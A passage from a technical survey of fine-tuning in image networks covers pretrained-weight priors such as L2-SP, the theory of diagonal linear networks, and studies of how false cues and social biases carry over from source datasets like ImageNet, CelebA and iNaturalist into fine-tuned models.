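where $w_S$ is the pretrained value. If $h$ is nine times $\alpha$, the weight moves 90% of the way to $w^*$. If the target images don't constrain the weight at all, $h$ is zero and the weight keeps its pretrained value, whereas weight decay would shrink it to zero.

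The prior could also be narrower for some weights than for others. *The Interpreter Understands Your Meaning* (2023), a paper on speech translation, describes a version that keeps a weight closer to its pretrained value if changing it would hurt source-task performance more. Li and colleagues tried a penalty of this type on images and found no benefit over plain L2-SP. Both scored 85.1% on Stanford Dogs.

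Plain L2-SP did better than weight decay on every target tested. With a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, it raised accuracy on Stanford Dogs from 81.4% to 85.1%. With a network pretrained on Places 365, a dataset of scenes, it raised accuracy on 67 kinds of indoor scene from 79.6% to 84.2%. The Dogs result probably overstates the benefit, because the ImageNet weights that L2-SP stays close to may already have been trained on the test pictures.

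### How much the penalty helps

The measured benefit of a pretrained prior depends heavily on how well standard fine-tuning is tuned for comparison. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) took a Gaussian prior from pretraining, including estimates of how the weights vary together, and reported that it clearly beat standard fine-tuning, reducing error from 36% to 27% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024) repeated the comparison but tuned each method separately. Standard fine-tuning then had an error of about 19%, and the prior lowered it by less than three percentage points.

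Harvey and colleagues also tested the simpler prior, which gives every weight the same variance and amounts to L2-SP. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR. The table shows their accuracies on three fine-grained targets, averaged over three random training sets.

| Target | Training images per category | Pull towards zero | Pull towards pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 5 | 22.5% | 25.9% |
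| FGVC-Aircraft | 10 | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 10 | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Oxford Pets | 10 | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Oxford Pets | 93 | 86.4% | 86.4% |

On aircraft, the gain was nearly 11 points with ten images per category and almost zero with 50, as one would expect if the penalty acts as a prior that data can outweigh. The much larger gain on aircraft than on flowers or pets is harder to explain. ImageNet features separate aircraft variants poorly, so one might expect that keeping the network close to them would hurt performance.

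Other researchers did find harm on badly matched targets. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet, and *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) concluded that staying close to the initial model does not necessarily help on dissimilar targets. Similarity alone therefore doesn't predict when the penalty is useful. Li and colleagues and Harvey and colleagues used only ImageNet and Places 365 as sources, so their results don't show how well a prior centred on iNaturalist weights would work.

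### A network simple enough to solve

Most fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the preference comes only from the starting point and how training moves away from it. In the two-weight model, L2-SP with a very small $\alpha$ gives the same answer as gradient descent without a penalty, (0.9, 0.1). Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, note that this equivalence holds for simple linear models but not in general. With two layers, training can reach a solution other than the closest one in weight space.

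Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out the preference exactly for a diagonal linear network. This network receives $D$ numbers, which play the part of features, and predicts a weighted sum of them, $\sum_d\beta_dx_d$. Each coefficient is built from the weights of two layers:

$$\beta_d=v_d^+w_d^+-v_d^-w_d^-.$$

Here $w$ stands for first-layer weights and $v$ for second-layer weights. The plus path supplies positive coefficients and the minus path negative ones. "Diagonal" means that each feature has its own paths and doesn't mix with other features in the hidden layer.

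The network can make the same predictions as ordinary linear regression, but it learns differently. If $g_d$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $\beta_d$, training in very small steps changes the coefficient at the rate

$$\frac{d\beta_d}{dt}=-\left[(w_d^+)^2+(v_d^+)^2+(w_d^-)^2+(v_d^-)^2\right]g_d.$$

A coefficient computed from large weights changes faster during fine-tuning. Pretraining enlarges the weights of the features the pretraining task uses and leaves the others small, so fine-tuning can reach a solution that uses those features sooner than one that uses other features.

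Three numbers describe the set-up:

- $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, equal to $w^2+v^2$ for each feature.
- $\lambda$ is the balance between the layers, equal to $(w^2-v^2)/c$. It is near 1 if the first layer starts with most of the weight and near −1 if the second layer does.
- $\gamma$ is the value given to all second-layer weights before fine-tuning, which corresponds to replacing the head.

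Anguita and colleagues also rebalance the paths at this point by setting both first-layer weights of each feature to $w_d^++w_d^-$. The two paths then cancel, so every prediction starts at zero.

Their Theorem 4.1 applies when fine-tuning goes on until the network fits the target's training data perfectly. Of all the coefficients that achieve this, training ends at those with the smallest total cost $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

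$$q_k(z)=\tfrac14\sqrt{k}\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{1+u^2}+u\,\operatorname{arcsinh}u\bigr),\qquad u=2z/\sqrt{k},$$

and

$$k_d=\left(2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_{PT,d}/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2\right)^2.$$

In these formulas, $z$ is a feature's coefficient after fine-tuning, $q_k(z)$ is the penalty on that coefficient, and $\hat\beta_{PT,d}$ is the same feature's coefficient at the end of pretraining. A larger pretrained coefficient gives a larger $k_d$, which lowers the penalty for using the feature. The inverse hyperbolic sine, arcsinh, is close to its input for small values and grows like a logarithm for large ones, so the penalty is about $z^2/(2\sqrt{k})$ when $z$ is small compared with $\sqrt{k}$ and roughly proportional to the size of $z$ when it is large. The paper's appendix implies $2\gamma^2$ where the theorem has $\gamma^2$, but the two agree when $\gamma=0$.

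### What an inherited feature costs

Take $c=0.001$, $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0$, and suppose a feature needs a coefficient of 0.5 on the target task. If pretraining never used the feature, $\hat\beta_{PT}=0$ and

$$\sqrt{k}=0.002\times(1+1)=0.004.$$

Then $u=2\times0.5/0.004=250$, and the cost is

$$0.001\times(1-250.002+250\times6.2146)\approx1.305.$$

If the feature had a coefficient of 1 after pretraining, then

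$$\sqrt{k}=0.002\times\left(1+\sqrt{1+1000^2}\right)\approx2.002.$$

Now $u\approx0.4995$, and the cost is

$$0.5005\times(1-1.1178+0.4995\times0.4808)\approx0.0612.$$

Learning an unused feature takes about 21 times as much training as learning the inherited one. When fine-tuning starts, the inherited feature's coefficient moves about 500 times faster for the same slope. The difference in total training is smaller because the weights behind an unused feature grow during training, which speeds up its learning.

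The cost matters most when the target data cannot separate two features. Suppose an inherited feature and an unused one have identical values in every target image, so only the sum of their coefficients affects the fit. If the sum has to be 0.5, the total cost is lowest when each feature's share is proportional to its $\sqrt{k}$, which gives the inherited feature about 0.499 and the other about 0.001. Someone inspecting the finished network would conclude that the target task depends on the inherited feature, though the target images support either one equally well.

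In this model, fine-tuning is biased toward whichever feature pretraining made large, whether or not it is the right one for the new task. The theorem compares only solutions that fit the target data perfectly, so target images in which the two features differ can override this bias.

### Four fine-tuning regimes

The 21-fold advantage depends on the starting weights. With $\lambda=0.99$, the advantage is 36-fold, because almost all the initial weight is in the first layer. With $\lambda=-0.99$, it is only 2.7-fold, because the second layer held most of the weight and the engineer discarded it with the old head. With $\lambda=0$ but $c=1$, it drops to 1.2-fold, because even the unused features start with large weights.

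Anguita and colleagues describe these differences with two measures taken from Lippl and Lindsey. The first is how fast the penalty rises with the new coefficient. If the coefficient grows by 1%, the penalty grows by between 1% and 2%. At 2%, the penalty is quadratic, so two coefficients of 0.25 incur half the penalty of one of 0.5, and training spreads the solution over many features. At 1%, splitting a coefficient doesn't reduce the penalty, and training tends to find solutions that use few features. Theorists call training in the 1% case "rich", because in larger networks it goes with learning new features, and training in the 2% case "lazy", because it mostly reweights existing ones.

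The other measure is pretraining dependence, the percentage change in cost if the pretrained coefficient had been 1% larger. It ranges from 0 (no effect) to −1 (the largest possible reduction). Together the two measures define four regimes.

| Regime | Cost of a coefficient | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Proportional to its size, and equal for all features | $\lambda$ near −1, $\gamma$ near 0 |
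| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Proportional to its square divided by the pretrained coefficient | $c$ near 0, $\lambda$ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Proportional to its square, and equal for all features | Very large $c$ or $\gamma$ |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between these extremes, with a discount for inherited features | Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ |

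No choice of starting weights gives both the strongest discount for inherited features and the strongest preference for using few of them. Anguita and colleagues proved that the sum of the two measures lies between 1 and 2, so a pretraining dependence of −1 is possible only when the penalty behaves quadratically. For the inherited feature in the worked example, the measures are about 1.96 and −0.96, close to the lazy, dependent extreme. With $\lambda=-0.99$ they are about 1.27 and −0.27, so most of the discount is gone but the preference for few features is stronger.

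The best regime depends on the target. When the target shared no features with the source, starting close to the rich, independent regime gave the lowest error. When both tasks used exactly the same features, the lazy, dependent regime was best. When the target needed only a few of the source's features, the rich, dependent regime was best. Moving from iNaturalist's thousands of plant and animal species to 200 bird species might be a case of this last kind, but the study didn't include a fine-grained source.

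The advice changes if the source data were too scarce for the network to learn the right coefficients. A negative $\lambda$ could then lower the error even when the two tasks shared all their features, because it left fine-tuning freer to correct what the network had learned badly.

These results about error are less secure than the theorem about cost. Anguita and colleagues derived them with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that reduces a problem with very many coefficients to one about a single typical coefficient. The method is not rigorous in general, though mathematicians have confirmed its predictions for several related problems. The researchers also checked the predicted errors by training diagonal networks with 5,000 inputs. Both the predictions and the checks use idealised data, with random Gaussian inputs, no label noise and independent features. In real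 photographs, features such as wings and feathers are strongly correlated.

### Tests on ResNets and Transformers

To test whether initial weights matter in the same way in deeper networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two. They imitated a negative $\lambda$ by shrinking the initial weights of all but the last stage of the backbone. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the shrinkage factors did not rank consistently. Enlarging all the initial weights reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts for a large $c$. Smaller initial weights in the head helped when there was a moderate number of target images.

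They also measured how many dimensions the last layer's activations effectively varied in. With the helpful settings, fine-tuning lowered this number, and nearly all the remaining dimensions were already present in the pretrained network. We would expect this if fine-tuning selected a subset of the inherited features, though the measurement doesn't identify any of those features. Lippl and Lindsey had seen the same pattern when they shrank a pretrained ResNet's weights just before fine-tuning, which also raised accuracy. Vision transformers showed the pattern without shrinking, and shrinking their weights didn't improve accuracy.

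Shrinking the early layers still helped when the researchers fine-tuned on house numbers instead of CIFAR-100 photographs. It also lowered the error of a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic with remainders. The Transformer first learned to add and multiply modulo 33, 145 and 194, then trained further on one of nine moduli. New moduli such as 55, which shares a prime factor with 33 and another with 145, were easier than moduli such as 49, which shares none with the original three.

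These experiments support the advice about layer sizes better than the exact penalty, because the researchers could not control how many features the tasks shared, and a ResNet has non-linear units, batch normalisation and connections that skip layers. In a diagonal network, the features are fixed inputs and fine-tuning can change only their coefficients, whereas a real network can also change the features themselves. Lippl and Lindsey found that, in networks with one hidden layer of non-linear units, fine-tuning could benefit from a source feature that was only similar to the one the target needed, provided the target relied on its features about equally.

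### Inherited signs and inherited mistakes

Real pretrained weights may also carry over a preference for the sign that a feature had in pretraining, which the rebalancing step removes. Rebalancing makes both paths start out equal, so in the worked example the inherited feature would have the same penalty of 0.0612 for a coefficient of −0.5. Anguita and colleagues removed the sign preference deliberately, to isolate the overlap between features.

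Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, kept it. In their September 2026 paper, fine-tuning starts from the pretrained coefficients $\beta^0$, and the two layers are almost exactly balanced. To a first approximation, the cost is then

$$R(\beta)=\sum_{\text{new}}|\beta_j|+\sum_{\text{inherited}}\left(|\beta_i|-\operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\,\beta_i\right).$$

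A coefficient of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5 on a new feature, 0 on an inherited feature that keeps its sign, and 1 on an inherited feature that has to change sign. The size of the pretrained coefficient has only a minor effect. Ordinary fine-tuning lies between the two set-ups, because a new head discards the signs in the last layer while the backbone keeps its own.

This cost determines how much data a good start can save. Let $d$ be the number of candidate features and $s$ the number that the target really depends on. Let $m$ be the number of those that the start lacks or has with the wrong sign, and $f_0$ the number of inherited features that are irrelevant to the target. If the labels contain no noise, Declèves and colleagues proved that fine-tuning finds the correct coefficients, with high probability, once the number of examples reaches a constant times

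$$s+f_0+m\log d,$$

plus a small term that depends on the required certainty. The logarithm is the price of searching for a feature among all $d$ candidates, and fine-tuning pays it only for the features it still has to find.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 candidate features matter. Without pretraining, $m=50$ and the expression is about 510. If the start already has 45 of them with the right signs, the expression falls to about 96, less than a fifth of that. If the start also has 200 irrelevant features, it rises to about 296. These numbers compare guarantees, which may be pessimistic, and they don't give actual sample sizes because the constant is unknown.

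The irrelevant features are false positives inherited from pretraining. The approximate penalty does not remove them, because an inherited feature that keeps its sign adds nothing to the penalty, whether or not it is relevant. With noiseless labels and enough examples, the data alone force the coefficients of these features to zero, but the features can remain if the labels are noisy.

When labels are noisy, training also has to stop early, before the network fits their errors. In one simulation with 300 features, 40 of them relevant, the test error was lowest after 33 steps along the training path, where each step adds or removes features. By the end of the path, the error was more than 2,000 times higher, and 297 features had non-zero coefficients. Declèves and colleagues gave a stopping rule and proved that, with enough data and strong enough signals, a network stopped by this rule has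 found all the relevant features and added no new irrelevant ones. But the guarantee allows any of the inherited false positives to remain, and in general this is still true with more data.

More data reduces the harm to predictions. The bound on the total error in the coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the coefficients of the false positives must become small. But they need not reach zero, so a list of the features with non-zero coefficients could still include some that have nothing to do with the target, even if the predictions are nearly perfect.

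The weighted Lasso, a regression method, avoids this problem by using the same pretrained knowledge differently. It penalizes every non-zero coefficient, but penalizes inherited features less. Because the penalty never falls to zero, the method can remove inherited false positives, and under its own conditions it recovers exactly the right set of features. It also ignores the inherited signs, so wrong signs don't affect it. In simulations without false positives, fine-tuning succeeded reliably when few relevant features were missing but deteriorated sharply as more were missing, while the weighted Lasso deteriorated more gradually.

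Declèves and colleagues assume independent Gaussian inputs, and their results for the noisy case describe an idealised training path in the limit of perfectly balanced layers. Their model shows that fine-tuning can leave irrelevant inherited features in place, but not how often this happens in an image network.

### Adding a new feature to the old ones

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a similar problem in a non-linear network whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, as in a ResNet. The network has already learned $m$ features perfectly from the source task, and the target task needs those and one more. They proved that the number of examples needed to learn the extra feature grows in proportion to the number of inputs to the network, however many features it already has. Learning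 all $m+1$ features from scratch would take at least on the order of $m$ times as many examples.

The proof requires the head to train much faster than the hidden layer, an extreme version of the common advice to give the head a higher learning rate. It also assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal source features, many more inputs than features, and a spare hidden unit with very small weights. The spare unit can then learn the new feature before the old ones change noticeably.

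In their simulation, the network had 500 inputs, 20 inherited features and 4,000 target examples. Every method that trained the hidden layer reached nearly zero training error, so the methods performed differently on new data because they found different solutions. Ordinary full fine-tuning damaged the inherited features and did worse on new data than either training the head faster or applying L2-SP to the hidden layer. Applying L2-SP to all the weights, including the head, made the results much worse. The simulation suits L2-SP unusually well because the inherited features were already exactly right. Boursier and Flammarion point out that L2-SP can hinder a network when the new task needs small changes to the old features.

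## Weak features and false cues inherited from the source

A prior centred on the pretrained weights helps only if the features in those weights suit the new task. Some features can be undertrained, meaning that the target task needs them but training on the source barely developed them. Others can be false cues, which the network learned to use as evidence for a category because they often appeared with it in the source, as a bird feeder might with hummingbirds.

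Fine-tuning starts with a new head, which removes any direct link between a feeder and a source label, but a false cue can survive in the backbone if one unit responds to several things at once. Suppose a unit's output is $h+0.6r$, where $h$ measures how much a bird's head looks like a hummingbird's, and $r$ is 1 if the picture contains a feeder and 0 if not. If the target's training images contain no feeders, $r$ is always 0 and the unit seems to detect only hummingbirds, so the new head learns a positive weight from it to the hummingbird species. If a later photo shows a finch at a feeder, the unit outputs at least 0.6, which raises the hummingbird scores.

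### Neck markings and a bird feeder

Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, looked for undertrained features and false cues in networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CUB. To test for undertrained features, they blurred a photograph of a bird with a dark neck, except for a patch of neck and a patch of tail, and searched for the five photographs with the most similar features. The search returned birds with colourful necks whether it used the original ImageNet features or the fine-tuned ones. A network trained from scratch on CUB named the species correctly from the blurred picture, while the linear probe and the fine-tuned network got it wrong.

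Yang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's coarser categories left the neck features undertrained, and that fine-tuning then relied on features that were already strong. This fits the diagonal network of the previous section, which needs much more training to use a feature with a small pretrained coefficient.

Yang and colleagues give a bird feeder as an example of a false cue. When they showed only a bird's head and tail to a linear probe, a fine-tuned network and a network trained from scratch, all three identified the species correctly. When they uncovered one more patch, which contained a feeder, the linear probe and the fine-tuned network changed to a wrong answer, but the network trained from scratch did not. They attribute the change to ImageNet images of another kind of bird, whose head often appears with a feeder.

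Counting feeders in both datasets would help test that explanation. CUB may also show some species mostly at feeders, in which case the pretrained network could have learned the false association during fine-tuning. The network trained from scratch might have avoided the error only because it never learned to detect feeders. The examples are single photographs chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either problem is.

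In the paper, the network trained from scratch was right and the fine-tuned one was wrong on 3.08% of CUB's test images, or about 178 photographs. This is negative transfer on those images, but the figure doesn't measure the overall effect of fine-tuning because it leaves out the photographs that only the fine-tuned network got right, of which there are probably many more.

Chance also produces some disagreement between any two networks. The fine-tuned network was wrong on 22% of the test images, and the network trained from scratch was right on about 14% of those, or 3.08% of all test images. In Neyshabur and colleagues' clipart experiment, two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights were each right on about 16% of the other's mistakes. The datasets are different, so the comparison is rough, but the 3.08% could arise without any inherited defect. A better count would use several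 networks of each kind and include only the images that the fine-tuned networks usually got wrong and the networks trained from scratch usually got right.

### A causal diagram and a remedy

Yang and colleagues describe false cues with a causal diagram of the source dataset $D$, the features $F$ and the prediction $Y$. In the diagram, $D$ shapes $F$, which the classifier uses to produce $Y$, and $D$ also affects $Y$ directly. This makes $D$ a confounder, a common cause of $F$ and $Y$ that can create a misleading correlation between them.

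If the engineer had the source data, they could remove the confounding by working out the prediction separately for each part of $D$ and averaging the results. Since they often don't have it, Yang and colleagues use front-door adjustment, which places an intermediate variable $Z$ between the features and the prediction:

$$p(Y\mid do(F))=\sum_z p(z\mid F)\sum_f p(f)\,p(Y\mid f,z).$$

The notation $do(F)$ means setting the features to given values instead of observing them. An image's own features determine only how likely each $z$ is. For each $z$, the inner sum averages the prediction over the features $f$ of images in general, so a correlation between $f$ and $Y$ that comes from the source data should average out. In the network, $z$ stands for a set of image patches. Two attention modules approximate the sums by computing weighted averages over patches and channels. An extra penalty limits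 how much information passes from the features to the classifier.

The source data can affect a fine-tuned network's prediction only through its weights, so it isn't clear what the direct arrow from $D$ to $Y$ in the diagram represents. The paper's proof that the penalty reduces dependence on $D$ also assumes that $Y$ is independent of $D$. This contradicts the diagram unless $Y$ means the true label in the proof and the prediction in the diagram. The derivation is therefore better read as a motivation for the method than as proof that it removes false cues.

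For undertrained features, the method finds the wrong category that the network most easily confuses with the right one. It picks the nine channels whose head weights differ least between the two categories, so these channels currently do little to separate the categories. For each channel, it then crops the patch that triggers the strongest response. An added loss term makes matching patches, such as two necks, more similar within a species and less similar between species.

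The table shows accuracy with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues built on Bi-tuning, an earlier method that applies a similar loss to whole images.

| Training method | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
| Bi-tuning | 82.9% | 88.5% | 84.0% |
| Bi-tuning and undertrained-feature term | 84.9% | 92.7% | 88.8% |
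| Bi-tuning and false-cue term | 84.2% | 91.8% | 87.5% |
| Bi-tuning and both terms | 85.0% | 92.9% | 89.7% |

On CUB, Bi-tuning alone accounts for nearly five of the seven points gained. Adding the false-cue term to the undertrained-feature term gained only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The false-cue term added about 2.5 points when the researchers used 15% of CUB's training images, or four or five per species. An inherited cue should matter most when there is little target data to correct it, so this larger gain is expected if the term works as intended. But limiting the information that reaches the classifier can also reduce overfitting, whatever the source.

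With the full method, the share of test images that only the network trained from scratch got right fell from 3.08% to 2.27%. But total errors also fell by about a third, so these images still made up about 15% of the remaining errors. The method raises accuracy, but these figures provide no evidence that it removes inherited errors in particular.

All the source weights in these experiments came from ImageNet. Pretraining on iNaturalist might well produce better neck features, since many of its bird species differ in their markings, but Yang and colleagues did not try it.

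### Planting a false cue in ImageNet

To find out whether a false cue really comes from the source, an experimenter can plant one there. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) did this in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, starting from a simple argument about linear classifiers. For an image with inputs $x$ and correct answer $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y)\,x,$$

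where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. If some input is zero in every target image, its part of the gradient is always zero, and its weight never changes. In the hummingbird example, $r$ is such an input, so the target images give training no reason to change the 0.6.

Salman and colleagues then added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, which cover 118 categories, without changing any labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset and transferred it to target datasets that contained no squares. They measured how often adding a square to a test image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A square can also cause errors by hiding part of the picture, so they made the same measurement on networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

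The networks pretrained on the altered source were more sensitive to the square on every target. The effect was strongest with a frozen backbone and weaker, but still present, after full fine-tuning. Even a small share of altered source images was enough to produce the effect, and altering more did not consistently strengthen it in the target network.

When squares were added at random to the target task's training images, so that the squares no longer predicted anything, full fine-tuning removed the bias but training with a frozen backbone did not. Only full fine-tuning can change the unit that responds to both the square and the dog.

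The result for full fine-tuning may depend on the architecture. When the researchers repeated the basic experiment on CIFAR-10 with other networks, the bias still transferred with frozen backbones. Under full fine-tuning, less of it transferred with every other architecture than with ResNet-18.

They also tested more natural cues. In one experiment, the source dataset contained photographs of cats without people and dogs with people. They fine-tuned the network on 485 new photographs of each animal, none with people. The network was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, even when fine-tuning updated all its layers.

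In another experiment, researchers used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, to train networks to tell young faces from old ones. The table shows how many images of each kind they used.

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target with women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
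| Balanced target | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

After training on either target, networks from the biased source still relied more on gender than networks from the balanced source, both with a frozen backbone and with full fine-tuning. Unlike the random squares, 10,000 balanced faces did not remove the bias completely.

Finally, Salman and colleagues looked for false cues that ImageNet already contains. Its categories include tennis balls and chain-link fences, so they pasted a yellow disc or a fence pattern over test images from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuned networks predicted some classes far more often than others, whereas networks trained from scratch were hardly affected. The same difference appeared on two fine-grained datasets, Birdsnap with both patterns and FGVC-Aircraft with the disc. A fence is more likely to appear in a real bird photograph than a large yellow disc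 is in an aircraft photograph, because people do photograph birds through fences.

### Overwriting the bias with target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained one source network to tell men from women in CelebA and three control networks on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned every layer on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 new attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between men and women, for instance how much more often the network wrongly reported bags under men's eyes than under women's.

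The network trained on gender was more biased than the most biased control for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), but not for the other seven. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data and harder to see than gender. The inherited bias faded with more target images. The difference between the sources disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

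Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the target's training images. Women originally made up 20% of the faces with eyebags in these images. The table shows the results of raising this share without changing the test images. The starting weights came from MoCo, a self-supervised method. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the network ranks a face with eyebags above one without.

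| Women among training faces with eyebags | Ranking accuracy | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the bias by about 40% without lowering accuracy. Giving more weight to existing photographs instead of collecting new ones also helped, but less, with a difference of −0.34 at 30%. For chairs in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, raising the share of women from 20% to 40% nearly eliminated the difference without lowering accuracy.

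This doesn't show that the inherited feature disappeared. The original target data were also skewed, so some of the −0.46 came from those data, and less skewed images should make any network less biased. The new images may also have taught the network a tendency that offsets the inherited one.

In the same study, Wang and Russakovsky examined undertrained features by training some source networks on one subtype of a category and others on a different subtype, such as blond or brown hair within "light hair". After fine-tuning on 128 images, ranking accuracy on a subtype was 0.124 lower on average when the source training data lacked it. With 1,024 images, the gap was only 0.036.

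In a more realistic case, the task was to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse dataset. The researchers fine-tuned on 128 images, 90% of them from COCO, whose photographs come mostly from richer places. ImageNet weights gave 8.4% accuracy, and weights from GeoDE, a more geographically diverse source, gave 13.1%. Raising Dollar Street's share of the training images from 10% to 20%, or about 13 more images, lifted accuracy with ImageNet weights to 21.7%. This was a larger gain than switching to GeoDE weights gave, though GeoDE weights would probably have benefited from the extra images too.

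### Why the two studies differ in emphasis

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. Freezing explains part of the difference, since it made the bias from the planted square much harder to remove. But Salman and colleagues also found bias after training every layer, so there must be other reasons.

The most important factor is probably whether the target data contain evidence against the cue. In the experiments with yellow squares and with people beside dogs, the cue never appeared in the target's training images, so no training example could correct the model's reliance on it. Wang and Russakovsky's target datasets always included both men and women. Salman and colleagues also found that target data could remove the bias when they added random squares to the target images and trained all the layers.

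The result on balanced CelebA faces is harder to reconcile with Wang and Russakovsky's findings. Bias remained after full fine-tuning on 10,000 images, more than twice as many as they needed for eyebags. This may be because Salman and colleagues used the same task, telling young from old, as both source and target. The network already did this fairly well with features that mixed age and gender, so there was little error left to drive a change in those features. Wang and Russakovsky's source network had learned gender itself and still had to learn the target attribute. They also used ResNet-50 and searched for good training settings, while Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18, the architecture that had been most susceptible to the planted square.

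The studies also have different standards of success. Salman and colleagues ask whether a biased source leaves any more bias than an unbiased one. Wang and Russakovsky ask whether an engineer can reduce the bias to a tolerable level without losing accuracy. Their eyebags network at 30% would meet the second standard, but its false positive rates for men and women still differed by 27 points.

An engineer has to know what the false cue is before adding counterexamples to it. After measuring a gender gap, an engineer can easily add images of women with eyebags, but wouldn't think to add fence patterns to a bird dataset without first suspecting that the network responds to them. The evidence is also limited. A 2026 review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that most work on bias transfer concerns language models and names Salman and colleagues as the exception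 in vision.

### Text in the corners of chest X-rays

More target data does not help if the cue also predicts the label in that data. When Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on a version of COCO in which the objects strongly predicted gender, increasing the target data from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the gap between biased and control sources.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) may describe a similar case in chest X-rays. The study examined a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Each layer of such a network has several attention heads, which compute how much each patch of the image contributes to the layer's output. X-rays often have a hospital label or patient number in one corner. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one of the network's 144 heads gave the patches in the top left corner more than twice as much attention, on average, as those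 in the centre, where the lungs are.

The network had not yet trained on any X-rays, so the head had not learned to read hospital labels. The head seems to respond to small areas of high contrast, since contrast in the corner, but not brightness, predicted its behaviour. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture, attention to the lungs rose by about half on average in the 123 images and did not change in the others.

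They then fine-tuned the network on X-rays. When they trained only the last two layers and the classification head, 122 of the 123 images still triggered the behaviour. When they trained all the layers, 121 still did, along with four that had not before. The average ratio of corner to central attention fell only from 35.6 to 29.2.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the labels were also useful in the target data, because hospitals differ in how common each disease is. Suppressing the head would then have brought no benefit during training, which might even have strengthened it. If so, the result reflects both inheritance and relearning, since the head came from ImageNet-21k but the network may have learned from the X-rays to use it for diagnosis. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) similarly traces failures of new output heads trained on frozen CLIP features to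 both the pretraining and the target data.

A simpler possible explanation is that the head survived because its weights barely moved, since the researchers fine-tuned on only 200 images with a low learning rate that was even lower in the earlier layers. To separate these explanations, they propose fine-tuning on two sets of equal size, one with the labels and one with them removed. If the head persisted in both, the cue's usefulness in the target task could not be the main reason.

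It's also unclear whether the head affects diagnoses. In a separate classifier already fine-tuned on X-rays, disabling the head changed 5% of the predictions, and the changes were no more common among the 123 images than among the rest. Disabling three suspect heads changed 10%, again with no clear difference between the two groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result would be the same if the classifier didn't use the labels. Painting over the labels and checking whether the diagnoses change would be a more direct test, because no part of the network could then use them.

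*From Global to Local* (2025), a study of social bias in CLIP, defines bias transfer as a pretrained model's biases causing biases in the model built from it. The X-ray study shows only that an attention pattern persisted. To show bias transfer, it would need a comparison network that started without the corner-attending head.

### What citizen-science photographs could pass on

The false cues in a fine-grained source may differ from planted squares and ImageNet's tennis balls. On iNaturalist, volunteers choose what, where and when to photograph, so a species can become associated with a habitat, region, season or typical camera distance. For example, ducks usually appear on water, and seabirds are often far away. Some species also have far fewer photographs than others, which could leave their features undertrained.

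Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *DivShift*, measured several of these imbalances in 7.3 million iNaturalist photographs of plants from western North America. Over 90% of the photographs came from land that people had heavily modified, although such land covers only about 37% of the area. California had 6.22 observations per square kilometre and Alaska 0.01. The City Nature Challenge, a single event in late April, supplied fewer than 6% of the observations but included more than half of the species.

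The researchers measured how much these differences matter by training a ResNet-18 on one group of photographs and testing it on another. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with held-out photographs from the training group. Casual observers had fewer than 50 confirmed observations, and engaged observers had more than 1,000.

| Training photographs | Test photographs | Change in accuracy (points) |
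|---|---|---|
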